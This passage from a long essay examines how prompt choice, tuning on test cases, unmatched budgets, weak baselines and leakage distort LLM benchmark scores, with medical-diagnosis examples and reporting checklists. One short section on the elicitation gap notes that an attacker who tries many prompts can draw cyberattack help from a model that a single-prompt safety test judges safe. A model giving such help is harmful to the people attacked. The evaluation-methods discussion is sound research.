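Splitting the data between choosing a prompt and testing it makes each estimate less precise. A team with only 100 labelled cases might use 50 for each, and the standard error of the test score would then be 6.5 points. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the measured gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

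Repeated splitting makes better use of a small set of questions. The team chooses a prompt on one part and scores it on the rest, repeats this with many different splits, and averages the results. Because the best prompt may differ between splits, the average describes the procedure for choosing a prompt rather than any single prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a method of this kind on mathematics questions, and the method's estimates were within 0.1 points of the reference value. Another method, which used only 5% of the prompt–question pairs, gave estimates more than 8 points too low.

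Among the diagnostic studies already described, those by Savage and colleagues and by Taherinezhad and colleagues used separate development and test cases.

### Medprompt, component by component

Medprompt is a well-known case of heavy prompt tuning with a proper check. Nori, Lee and colleagues developed it at Microsoft to see how well GPT-4 could do on medical exams without special medical training, and described it in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023).

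Medprompt combines few-shot examples, chain-of-thought and self-consistency. GPT-4 first answers a large set of training questions with written reasoning, and a program discards the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. For each new question, the program finds the five most similar remaining training questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer is used as the final answer.

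Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* shows how accuracy rose on MedQA as the researchers added each component:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 81.7% | |
| Random examples | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Random examples with reasoning | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Similar examples with reasoning | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| The same, with five votes and shuffled options | 90.2% | +1.8 |

(The paper credits the last step with 2.2 points. That matches a larger version, with 20 examples and 11 votes, which reached 90.6%.)

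Reasoning made the largest difference, but the size of each gain depends on the order in which the components were added. Examples added 2.2 points to a prompt without reasoning, and they might have added more or less to a prompt that already had it. A prompt can have no examples, random examples or similar examples, with or without reasoning, and with or without voting. The table covers five of these twelve combinations. Nori and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest averaging each component's gain over all possible orders, which would take many more runs.

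They also compared two sources of reasoning in prompts with five fixed examples and no voting. Accuracy was 83.8% with reasoning written by clinical experts and 86.9% with reasoning written by GPT-4. This fits Pushkin and colleagues' finding that models did better when the example solutions were their own rather than human-written, although GPT-4's explanations were also longer and more detailed than the experts'.

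To check for inflation, the Medprompt researchers set aside a random 20% of every dataset and didn't look at it until the prompt was final. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these questions and 90.6% on the rest, so there is no sign that tuning inflated the score. Selection may have raised the competing scores of Google's Med-PaLM models more, because their published results came from trying several prompting strategies and keeping the best one for each dataset, while Medprompt used one strategy throughout.

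### Thirty-two samples against five examples

In December 2023, Google introduced Gemini Ultra, claiming it was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. Google compared Gemini's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4% and disclosed in a footnote that the evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques. GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five solved examples, while Gemini's came from 32 chain-of-thought samples per question and a rule for combining them.

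The rule, uncertainty routing, accepts the majority answer if enough of the 32 samples agree. Otherwise, it falls back on the answer the model gives without reasoning at temperature 0. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also contains the scores for both models under the same methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
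| 32 reasoned samples, majority vote | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned samples, uncertainty routing | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead with three of the four methods. With the fourth, Gemini led by 2.7 points instead of the advertised 3.6. That comparison was fair in some respects, because both models got 32 samples and Google set each model's agreement threshold on separate validation questions. But the results don't support a general claim that Gemini Ultra had more knowledge than GPT-4, because the ranking depended on a rule that raised Gemini's score by 5 points and didn't improve GPT-4's.

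Microsoft responded the same month. *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4 scored 89.1% on MMLU with the original Medprompt and 89.56% with 20 votes instead of five. Microsoft then added a simpler prompt and a rule for combining the two sets of answers, which raised the score to 90.10%, just above Gemini's 90.04%. That lead is about eight of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU's test set, far too small to show which model is better. Microsoft also reached it only after several rounds of improvement aimed at beating a known score.

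### Matched budgets

A fair comparison gives each side the same budget, but there are several kinds of budget. The most obvious is computation, which researchers can count in samples, tokens or dollars. Mergen and colleagues didn't match computation when they compared five chain-of-thought answers with a single direct one.

Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, show how much accuracy can depend on spending. They estimated what it would cost to answer all 1,273 MedQA questions:

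| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | about 88% | about $5 |
| GPT-4o with Medprompt | about 92% | about $50 |
| o1-preview, five votes | about 96% | about $500 |

Each step adds about 51 correct answers, which cost about 90 cents each in the first step and $9 each in the second. Readers would not see this difference in a paper that reported only the accuracies.

The same study reassessed Medprompt's components on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Without any examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 using the whole Medprompt procedure. Adding five examples lowered o1-preview's accuracy on MedQA, and examples were neutral or harmful on average across all the tests. A prompt tailored to the task helped slightly, and voting helped on every test. Without special prompting, o1-preview evidently already did much of what Medprompt had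 added to GPT-4.

The wording of a prompt can change how many tokens a reasoning model uses. When told to take as much time as it needed, o1-preview used more reasoning tokens and tended to be more accurate than when the prompt described an emergency and asked for a quick answer. Two prompts with different instructions may therefore differ mainly in how much computation they trigger.

A few-shot score can also depend on labelled cases that never appear in the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that many "few-shot" results relied on far more than a few examples, because researchers had used large labelled sets to choose the prompt. They tested nine models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation, using five examples of a factual relation, such as people's birthplaces, and up to 16 candidate prompts. Prompts chosen with only those five examples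 were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the prompt that scored best on held-out questions. Some of that gap may be the winner's curse, since the best prompt seems to have been chosen on the same questions used to score it. Perez and colleagues recommend comparing a tuned few-shot prompt with methods that use the same total amount of labelled data, such as training a model on all of it.

### Weak baselines

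A new method can also look good because its competitor is poor. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous conference submission, tried Medprompt's components on Llama 3.1 8B, with these results on MedQA:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct | 47.4% |
| Five random examples, answers only | 41.7% |
| Five random examples with reasoning | 60.7% |
| Five similar examples with reasoning | 61.3% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 64.0% |

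Medprompt's method of selecting similar examples gained only 0.6 points over random examples, the comparison that isolates the effect of selection. Comparing the similar examples only with the direct prompt would inflate that gain to 13.9 points. The best simple alternative, a one-sentence request for reasoning without any examples, scored 2.7 points higher than the similar examples.

The submission also concludes that its 8-billion-parameter Llama model outperforms the much larger GPT-3.5, whose score of 60.2% comes from another paper that used a different prompt. With a direct prompt, the same Llama model would have scored almost 13 points below GPT-3.5. Copying a score from an earlier paper takes little effort, but the comparison then reflects differences between the prompts as well as the models.

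A good set of baselines for a diagnostic study would include a direct prompt, a plain request for reasoning and, if the new method uses several samples, a vote over the same number of plain answers. Krazius and colleagues' comparison lacks the plain request for reasoning. They asked for the answer option alone in every prompt for the arithmetic questions, and left chain-of-thought prompting to future work.

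### Examples that overlap with the test

If a solved example in the prompt is also a test case, the model can copy the answer. Mergen and colleagues avoided this by removing from the test the 25 reports they used as examples, and the model got 76 of the other 117 right with the few-shot prompt, or 65%. If they had left the 25 in and the model had copied every label, it would have scored 101 out of 142, or 71%, which is almost as high as its score with the direct prompt, without getting any more of the other 117 right.

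Choosing few-shot examples by similarity makes it more likely that a prompt will include a duplicate of the test case, because the search will find any duplicate in the pool of examples. It can also find near-duplicates. A hospital's records may contain three reports on the same patient, written a few months apart, with similar wording and the same diagnosis. If one is in the test set and another is in the pool, the search will probably retrieve the second when the model is tested on the first. If this happens for 10% of test cases and the model always labels those correctly, a true accuracy of 70% is reported as 73%. Splitting the data by patient instead of by report keeps each patient's reports out of either the test set or the pool.

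Written criteria in a prompt can also leak test answers. A researcher who reads the model's mistakes on the test set and adds a rule for each one puts test answers into the prompt, even without quoting any case word for word. Automatic prompt optimisers do the same if they learn from test cases. Krazius and colleagues kept test cases out of the optimisation, and their optimised prompts averaged 74.1%, slightly below the direct prompt's 74.5%.

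Even a fairly chosen prompt can produce an inflated score if the model saw the test questions, or closely related text, during training. Google found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to HellaSwag, a commonsense test, raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%, compared with the 87.8% it reported without such data, though the number of examples in the prompt also differed. One safeguard is to use an exam newer than the model. Nori and colleagues used 275 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the release of the GPT-4 Turbo model they tested. Medprompt scored 92.7% and an ordinary five-example prompt scored 87.3%, so Medprompt's advantage doesn't depend on questions the model had memorised.

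### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Researchers sometimes use a model's labels as data to answer a further question. For example, they might have a model sort thousands of scan reports into progressive and stable disease, then test whether patients on one drug progress less often. If they can choose the prompt after seeing the result, they can inflate the drug's apparent effect as well as the model's reported accuracy.

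Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied this risk in social science. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks, such as detecting the political position of a manifesto, with at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. In 68.3% of the cases where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction.

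These figures describe what a researcher could find by searching for a false effect. Testing 18 models with five prompts each gives 90 chances to find one, and 90 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm 99% of the time. Honest researchers who make one reasonable choice have a lower but still substantial risk of error. Baumann and colleagues put it at 31% for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest. These percentages average the error rates for cases with and without a real difference, and missed effects were more common than false ones.

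In one analysis, prompt choice accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation, far less than the task did. No style of prompt was reliably safer than another. False results were still easy to find, because each new prompt changed some labels and so gave another chance of crossing the threshold for significance.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. Using only 100 human labels also helps, keeping false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined those labels with model labels without a statistical correction. However, a sample of 100 will miss many real effects.

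### When a tuned prompt is legitimate

A hospital that will use the best prompt it can find needs to know how accurate the model is with that prompt. It would learn little about the system it plans to run from a test that banned tuning. But this doesn't justify reporting the score from the cases used for tuning, because that score can be inflated. In the example with ten equal prompts, the hospital would expect an accuracy of 74.5% and get 70%.

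The score of a tuned prompt is legitimate if it comes from cases that were not used in the tuning and that resemble the ones a hospital using the prompt will see. Records from a later month are a better test than a random sample of the records used for development, because wording, equipment and the mix of patients change over time. The hospital also has to run the system that the researchers tested. If they took a vote over five answers and the hospital generates only one, the published score is for a different system. The same is true if the developer replaces the model with a new version, since a prompt tuned to one model may not suit the next.

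Comparisons between models also require equal effort in tuning the prompts. A team that spends a month tuning a prompt for one model and gives the other a single sentence can still report accurately how well its own system works. To claim that its model is better, it would have to tune both prompts with the same development cases, a similar number of attempts and the same budget for each answer. A hospital deciding which model to buy needs that comparison, though one that already has a contract for a model may not.

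## How prompt choice can hide what a model can do

A low score can lead readers to conclude that a model lacks an ability. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model failed the task with this prompt.
2. If the model could do the task, it would have succeeded with this prompt.
3. Therefore, the model cannot do the task.

A model may be able to answer questions that it is marked as getting wrong. Sometimes the scoring program has overlooked correct answers. But even when an expert has read every reply and confirmed the errors, the model can often get some of those questions right with a different prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 questions that each required working out a value from a patient's notes. It got 21.0% right with a direct prompt and 35.3% with a chain-of-thought prompt,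 so it got at least 143 questions wrong with the direct prompt but right with the chain-of-thought prompt.

A success is therefore stronger evidence about what a model can do than a failure is. If a model reliably solves new cases with one prompt, it can solve them, even if it fails with other prompts. A failure shows only that one prompt didn't work. A better argument would replace premise 2 with evidence that people skilled at prompting the model tried a range of prompts and settings, and none worked. The conclusion would then be that the model probably can't do the task with reasonable effort, and how probable that is would depend on what they tried.

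### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or computing time. Let *s*(*p*) be a model's accuracy with set-up *p*, and let *P* be all the set-ups that count as fair. The elicitation gap of *p* is the difference between the best accuracy attainable and the accuracy with *p*:

gap(*p*) = max *s*(*q*) over all *q* in *P* − *s*(*p*)

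The gap can't be negative, because *p* is one of the set-ups in *P*. Accuracy with any one prompt is therefore a lower bound on the best attainable accuracy. For Claude's medical calculations, the direct prompt's gap is about 14 points, or more if an untested prompt scores above 35.3%.

The bound applies to true accuracy. A measured score can be higher than true accuracy because of luck, leaked answers or a prompt chosen using the test cases. The set *P* also needs limits, since a prompt that listed the right answers would score 100%.

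*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the main techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. They include writing better prompts, giving the model a command line or internet access, choosing the best of several replies, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. The institute says such techniques can improve performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times as much computation.

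Safety evaluators care about the gap because they want to know what a determined person could get a model to do. Suppose a model helps with a cyberattack on only 10% of prompts. An attacker who tries 22 different prompts has about a 90% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent, and will usually notice when one works. A test with a single prompt would probably find nothing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a safety evaluation as only a lower bound on the risk. *The Elicitation Game* points out that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release.

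A doctor can't try many prompts and keep whichever one works, as the attacker can. If 22 prompts produce several different diagnoses, the doctor can't tell which is right until the biopsy result arrives, and the patient needs an answer before then. A model's high accuracy with its best prompt helps the doctor only if someone has already found that prompt by testing on cases with known diagnoses.

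### When to stop looking

Researchers can always try another prompt. If they can dismiss every failure because a better prompt might have worked, no experiment could disprove the claim that a model has an ability.

More capable models do not always need less elicitation. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on general-assistant tasks that require searching the web and reading files. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools and decides what happens next. Across three scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks varied by 28 points, the most of any model tested, while GPT-5.5's varied by only about 6. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold, and the results went against that prediction.

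The 28-point difference is an upper estimate of the scaffold's effect. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the difference includes any effect of the tools.

The practical answer to the objection is a stopping rule, which says in advance how much effort is enough. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed one in a set of example guidelines. It sorts failures into three types:

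- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task, such as a truncated prompt, a formatting mistake or a refusal.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix that may cause problems on other tasks.

The evaluators fix every spurious failure on a development set until they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or until they have dealt with the five most important and new ones are appearing. They then run the test set and leave any real failures as they are. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they have allowed a sufficient safety margin for abilities they didn't find. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score.

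On Mergen and colleagues' tumour reports, CoT with voting did better than a direct prompt on follow-up scans but worse on baseline scans. Under METR's rule, the team could use the development set to look for a prompt that handles both kinds of scan, but would then have to accept whatever errors remained on the test set.

METR allows evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success, which makes sense when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger. The rule would need to change for diagnosis, because it would credit the model with answers it never gave. For example, Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the rare-disease cases in Okonkwo and colleagues' test. Its score is close to zero if refusals count as errors and close to 100% if they count as successes. Neither score shows how many of the diseases the model could have named.

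METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses, and hadn't used them in a full evaluation when it published them. Other guidance is also new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft from the American standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. A document from the international network NAAIMES (2026) adds advice on elicitation for outside evaluators.

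The limit can also depend on who will use the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. For a hospital, the equivalent limit is what its own technical staff or its supplier could achieve. *P* then includes a prompt they could write in an afternoon, but probably not retraining the model on a million records.

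### Structured prompts on a public leaderboard

Aali and colleagues, who work at Stanford University, wanted to know how much a public leaderboard depends on its prompt. HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is a framework for running many models on the same tests, and its leaderboards typically use one fixed prompt for each test. The researchers took six models and seven tests, four of them medical, and compared HELM's direct prompt with four alternatives:

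- the same instruction in the layout of DSPy, a program for building prompts
- that layout with a request for reasoning
- reasoning plus solved examples chosen by random search
- reasoning plus instructions and examples chosen by the optimiser MIPROv2.

The search programs used only training cases, never the test cases. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven tests and, in the last column, accuracy on the medical calculations alone:

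| Model | Seven tests, HELM's prompt → CoT | Seven tests, best prompt | Medical calculations, HELM's prompt → CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% → 69.4% | 69.8% | 21.0% → 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% → 66.2% | 66.2% | 15.8% → 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% → 65.7% | 65.9% | 18.8% → 26.6% |
| o3 Mini | 70.9% → 72.7% | 73.2% | 34.0% → 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% → 64.0% | 64.2% | 11.3% → 22.5% |
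| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% → 59.0% | 60.4% | 4.7% → 20.8% |

Models gained an average of 6 percentage points when each used its best prompt. Qwen3 4B, the smallest, gained 12.6, and o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, gained 2.3. Each model's best prompt was the one with the highest test score, and choosing prompts this way could inflate the gains. The inflation must be small, though, because using the CoT prompt for every model raises the average from 60.5% to 66.2%, a gain of 5.7 points.

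The order of the models changed on five of the seven tests when each model had its best prompt. It changed on the same five tests when every model had the plain CoT prompt, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the best prompt for each model. Some models moved ahead by only a tiny margin, however. On the medical calculations, Claude overtook o3 Mini by 35.3% to 34.2%, which is well within the margin of error. The loss of o3 Mini's earlier 13-point lead is more important. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, Llama's lead over the much smaller Qwen3 4B shrank from about 20 points to 2.

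Some gains came from changing the prompt's layout, without asking for reasoning. o3 Mini achieved its best average with HELM's own instruction in the new layout and no request for reasoning. The same change of layout raised Llama's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 40.4% to 55.8%, and asking for reasoning then added nothing. This suggests that the original set-up failed to collect answers the model could give.

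On the medical calculations, by contrast, the reasoning itself improved accuracy. When the researchers kept the instructions and examples the same and removed only the reasoning, average accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% for GPT-4o and from 21.7% to 8.7% for Qwen3 4B.

Aali and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about diagnosis. Averaged over the six models, CoT added 10.0 points on the calculations and 5.3 on MedBullets, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It added only 1.4 points on finding errors in medical narratives and 1.3 on HeadQA, another medical exam, where most models already scored about 90%. This fits the earlier evidence that CoT helps most with calculation. The study also limited replies to under 200 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short and reduced the gains.

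In the same study, the two prompt-search methods raised the average only 0.1 points above plain CoT, from 66.2% to 66.3%. They added over 1,700 tokens to every question, compared with 164 for plain CoT. A team with little time could reasonably test the direct and CoT prompts, check the layout and stop there. But Aali and colleagues didn't test tools or repeated sampling, and Starace's results show that a change of scaffold can still matter a great deal.

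All six models are now old, and five of them don't reason at length unless asked. Horiuchi and colleagues found that asking newer models to reason at length had almost no effect when they diagnosed radiology cases. A direct prompt is therefore less likely to hide what a current model can do, if the model's reasoning is switched on.

### What published studies test and report

Researchers can miss what AI can do if they use a poor prompt or test an old model. The conclusion "AI cannot do this task" follows only if no available model would have done better than the one tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how often this is doubtful. They used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields.

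The Epoch Capabilities Index measures model ability by combining many benchmarks, and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. On this index, the best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. If the delay was instead a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers they could analyse that stated a test date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical paper does test a model behind the frontier, but the gap may be much smaller than the headline figure.

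The disclosure results don't depend on these dates. Of 524 full texts on models capable of reasoning, only 111 (21.2%) reported whether reasoning was on or off. This omission makes some scores almost impossible to interpret, since reasoning settings have changed accuracy by several points in tests where prompts had little effect. About 72% of full texts described the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model.

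Papers also often omit the exact prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that 97% reported the model's version but only 49% reported the exact prompt. Readers of the other 51% can't check whether the prompt forbade reasoning, left out the allowed labels or described the task badly.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. A doctor or policymaker can then read the conclusion without learning the details that would limit it, for example that the test used a small model with reasoning off.

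None of this shows that the papers' conclusions are wrong, because the audit didn't repeat any experiment with a newer model or a better prompt. If outdated models were the main reason for negative findings, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor expected this but didn't find it. The estimated difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20.

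Studies of diagnosis have relied heavily on simple prompts. Zhou and colleagues counted 278 studies based on prompting, of which 194 (70%) were zero-shot. All of those 194 date from before models that reason unprompted became common, so leaving out a request for reasoning mattered more then than it would now. The studies did not necessarily all underestimate their models, since experiments on patient records have found that CoT often leaves diagnostic accuracy unchanged and sometimes lowers it. The counts show that few researchers looked for a gap in accuracy between simple prompts and other prompts, but they don't establish that the gap is large.

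### The case for a plain prompt

Some researchers use a simple prompt on purpose. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked four models to diagnose 184 patients from the emergency intensive care unit of a hospital in Shenzhen. One model, Qiyuan, was a version of Qwen3-32B specialized for critical care. When the models had each patient's full record, Qiyuan got the main diagnosis right in 64.1% of cases, compared with 59.2% for GPT-5.1, 57.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 51.6% for the original Qwen3-32B.

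Zheng and colleagues gave all four models the same zero-shot prompt. They argue that doctors in intensive care expect a tool to work immediately and have no time to refine prompts, so accuracy without refinement is what matters there. They also argue that an identical prompt makes the comparison fair by removing differences in wording. They concede that better prompting might raise the scores and that their results therefore don't show the best the models could do.

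A score that requires an expert prompt writer on hand would mislead a hospital that has none. But a supplier can tune the prompt once and build it into the product, so that doctors don't have to write one. For that product, the tuned prompt is the realistic test, and testing with an improvised prompt would underestimate its accuracy.

The study's zero-shot prompt also contained more than a plain request for a diagnosis. It described the model as an experienced specialist with keen diagnostic ability, told it to order the diagnoses by priority and asked for terms from the International Classification of Diseases. Every model had its reasoning mode switched on, and two researchers had put each record into a standard format. The study therefore tested one untuned prompt in a carefully prepared set-up, which differs somewhat from a busy doctor pasting notes into a chat window.

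Giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a description of the model's expertise may help one model and do nothing for another. Their ranking of the four models holds for the prompt they used, and they recommend testing it with others, including chain-of-thought prompts.

The ranking may also depend on how strictly the researchers matched diagnoses. For each model, between 58% and 72% of the correct answers matched the reference in meaning but not in its exact disease code. Without those answers, Qiyuan would have 47 correct diagnoses, Qwen 40, DeepSeek 37 and GPT-5.1 31, so GPT-5.1 would drop from second place to last. These counts contradict the paper's claim that the ranking stayed the same under strict matching.

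### Three questions that need different tests

The dispute over plain prompts mostly disappears once a study says which of these questions it is trying to answer:

| Question | Prompts to test | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the model as people use it? | The prompt built into the product, or a sample of real users' prompts | Average accuracy and its spread, with refusals and unreadable answers counted as failures |
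| How accurate could it be? | Several strong prompts, with high reasoning effort and any permitted tools | The score on new cases, the effort spent and the stopping rule |
| Which model is better? | The same prompts for every model, and prompts tuned for each with equal effort | Every model's score with every prompt, and paired differences |

The same data can give very different estimates of a model's accuracy, depending on how people are assumed to prompt it. Suppose that 80% of the people who use Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 Mini for medical calculations ask directly and 20% ask for reasoning. Claude's accuracy is 21.0% when asked directly and 35.3% when asked for reasoning, so its average across these users is 0.8 × 21.0% + 0.2 × 35.3%, or 23.9%. The average for o3 Mini is 34.0%. If accuracy is all that matters, a hospital whose staff will write their own questions should choose o3 Mini.

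A supplier that can build the request for reasoning into its product would come to a different conclusion. The best scores in the experiment were 35.3% for Claude and 34.7% for o3 Mini, so the supplier has no clear reason to prefer either on accuracy and could choose by price or speed. Publishing only the direct-prompt scores would inform the first hospital correctly but mislead the supplier.

To measure how accurate a model is in real use, researchers need to know what people actually write. Few diagnostic studies collect real prompts, though Li and colleagues' work with patients' own questions comes closer. When the wording varies, a single average isn't enough. Suppose one tool is right 80% of the time for everyone, while another is right 95% of the time for doctors and 50% for worried patients. The first is safer, even if the averages are similar.

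A study that estimates a model's best attainable accuracy should describe its score as a lower bound and say what the researchers tried. Readers can judge how much room for improvement may be left from "62%, after testing a direct prompt, a CoT prompt and five votes on 200 development cases", but not from "62%" alone. The remaining errors also help readers judge this. If most of them are invented findings or misread scans, better wording is unlikely to help much. If many replies have the right reasoning but the wrong format, the researchers stopped looking for a better prompt too early.

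Comparing models is harder because there are two ways to treat them equally. Giving every model the same prompt takes little work and is easy to check, but the prompt may suit one of them better. Tuning a prompt for each model removes that advantage only if every model gets the same effort. Reporting both comparisons solves much of this problem. If a model leads with the shared prompts and also after equal tuning, the lead is probably real. If the ranking changes, as it did on five of Aali and colleagues' seven tests, researchers should report the change and not name a winner.

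Aali and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish scores for several prompts. This costs little for models that are cheap to run. For diagnosis, a minimum set might be a direct prompt with reasoning off where the model allows it, the same prompt with reasoning on, and a chain-of-thought prompt. These three scores would show whether a model's accuracy depends on being told to reason, and readers could use the score from the setup closest to their intended use.

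### What the reporting standards ask for

Medical journals use checklists of what a study of AI must report. TRIPOD-LLM, with 19 main items and 50 subitems, covers language models used for clinical prediction. STARD-AI covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition, so it is the closest match for many experiments on diagnostic tasks.

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that neither existing standard fully covers what they call the elicitation surface, meaning the model's exact version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy and sampling settings. They have an interest in finding a gap, since they propose their own checklist to fill it. Studies that follow the existing standards can still report these details. Zheng and colleagues, who used TRIPOD-LLM, report the model versions, reasoning mode, temperature and prompt.

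The proposed checklist, VERSIO-AI, has 13 items, and three of them form a core that most papers should include:

- the exact version of the model
- the scope of the claim, which should fit the kind of model tested
- whether the model used reasoning, if it can.

Meeting these takes about two sentences. For their experiment on tumour reports, Mergen and colleagues could write, for example, "We tested Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model without a reasoning mode. Our conclusions apply to this model and not to the best systems available." VERSIO-AI favours adding its items to existing standards, and offers them as a separate checklist for studies that no other standard covers.

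The three core items would prevent many misreadings, but a paper could include them all and still test only one bad prompt. Readers would know which model failed and whether it had reasoned, but not whether slightly different wording would have let it succeed. To show this, the paper also needs to print its prompts word for word and report the score for every prompt tested, including those that did worse.
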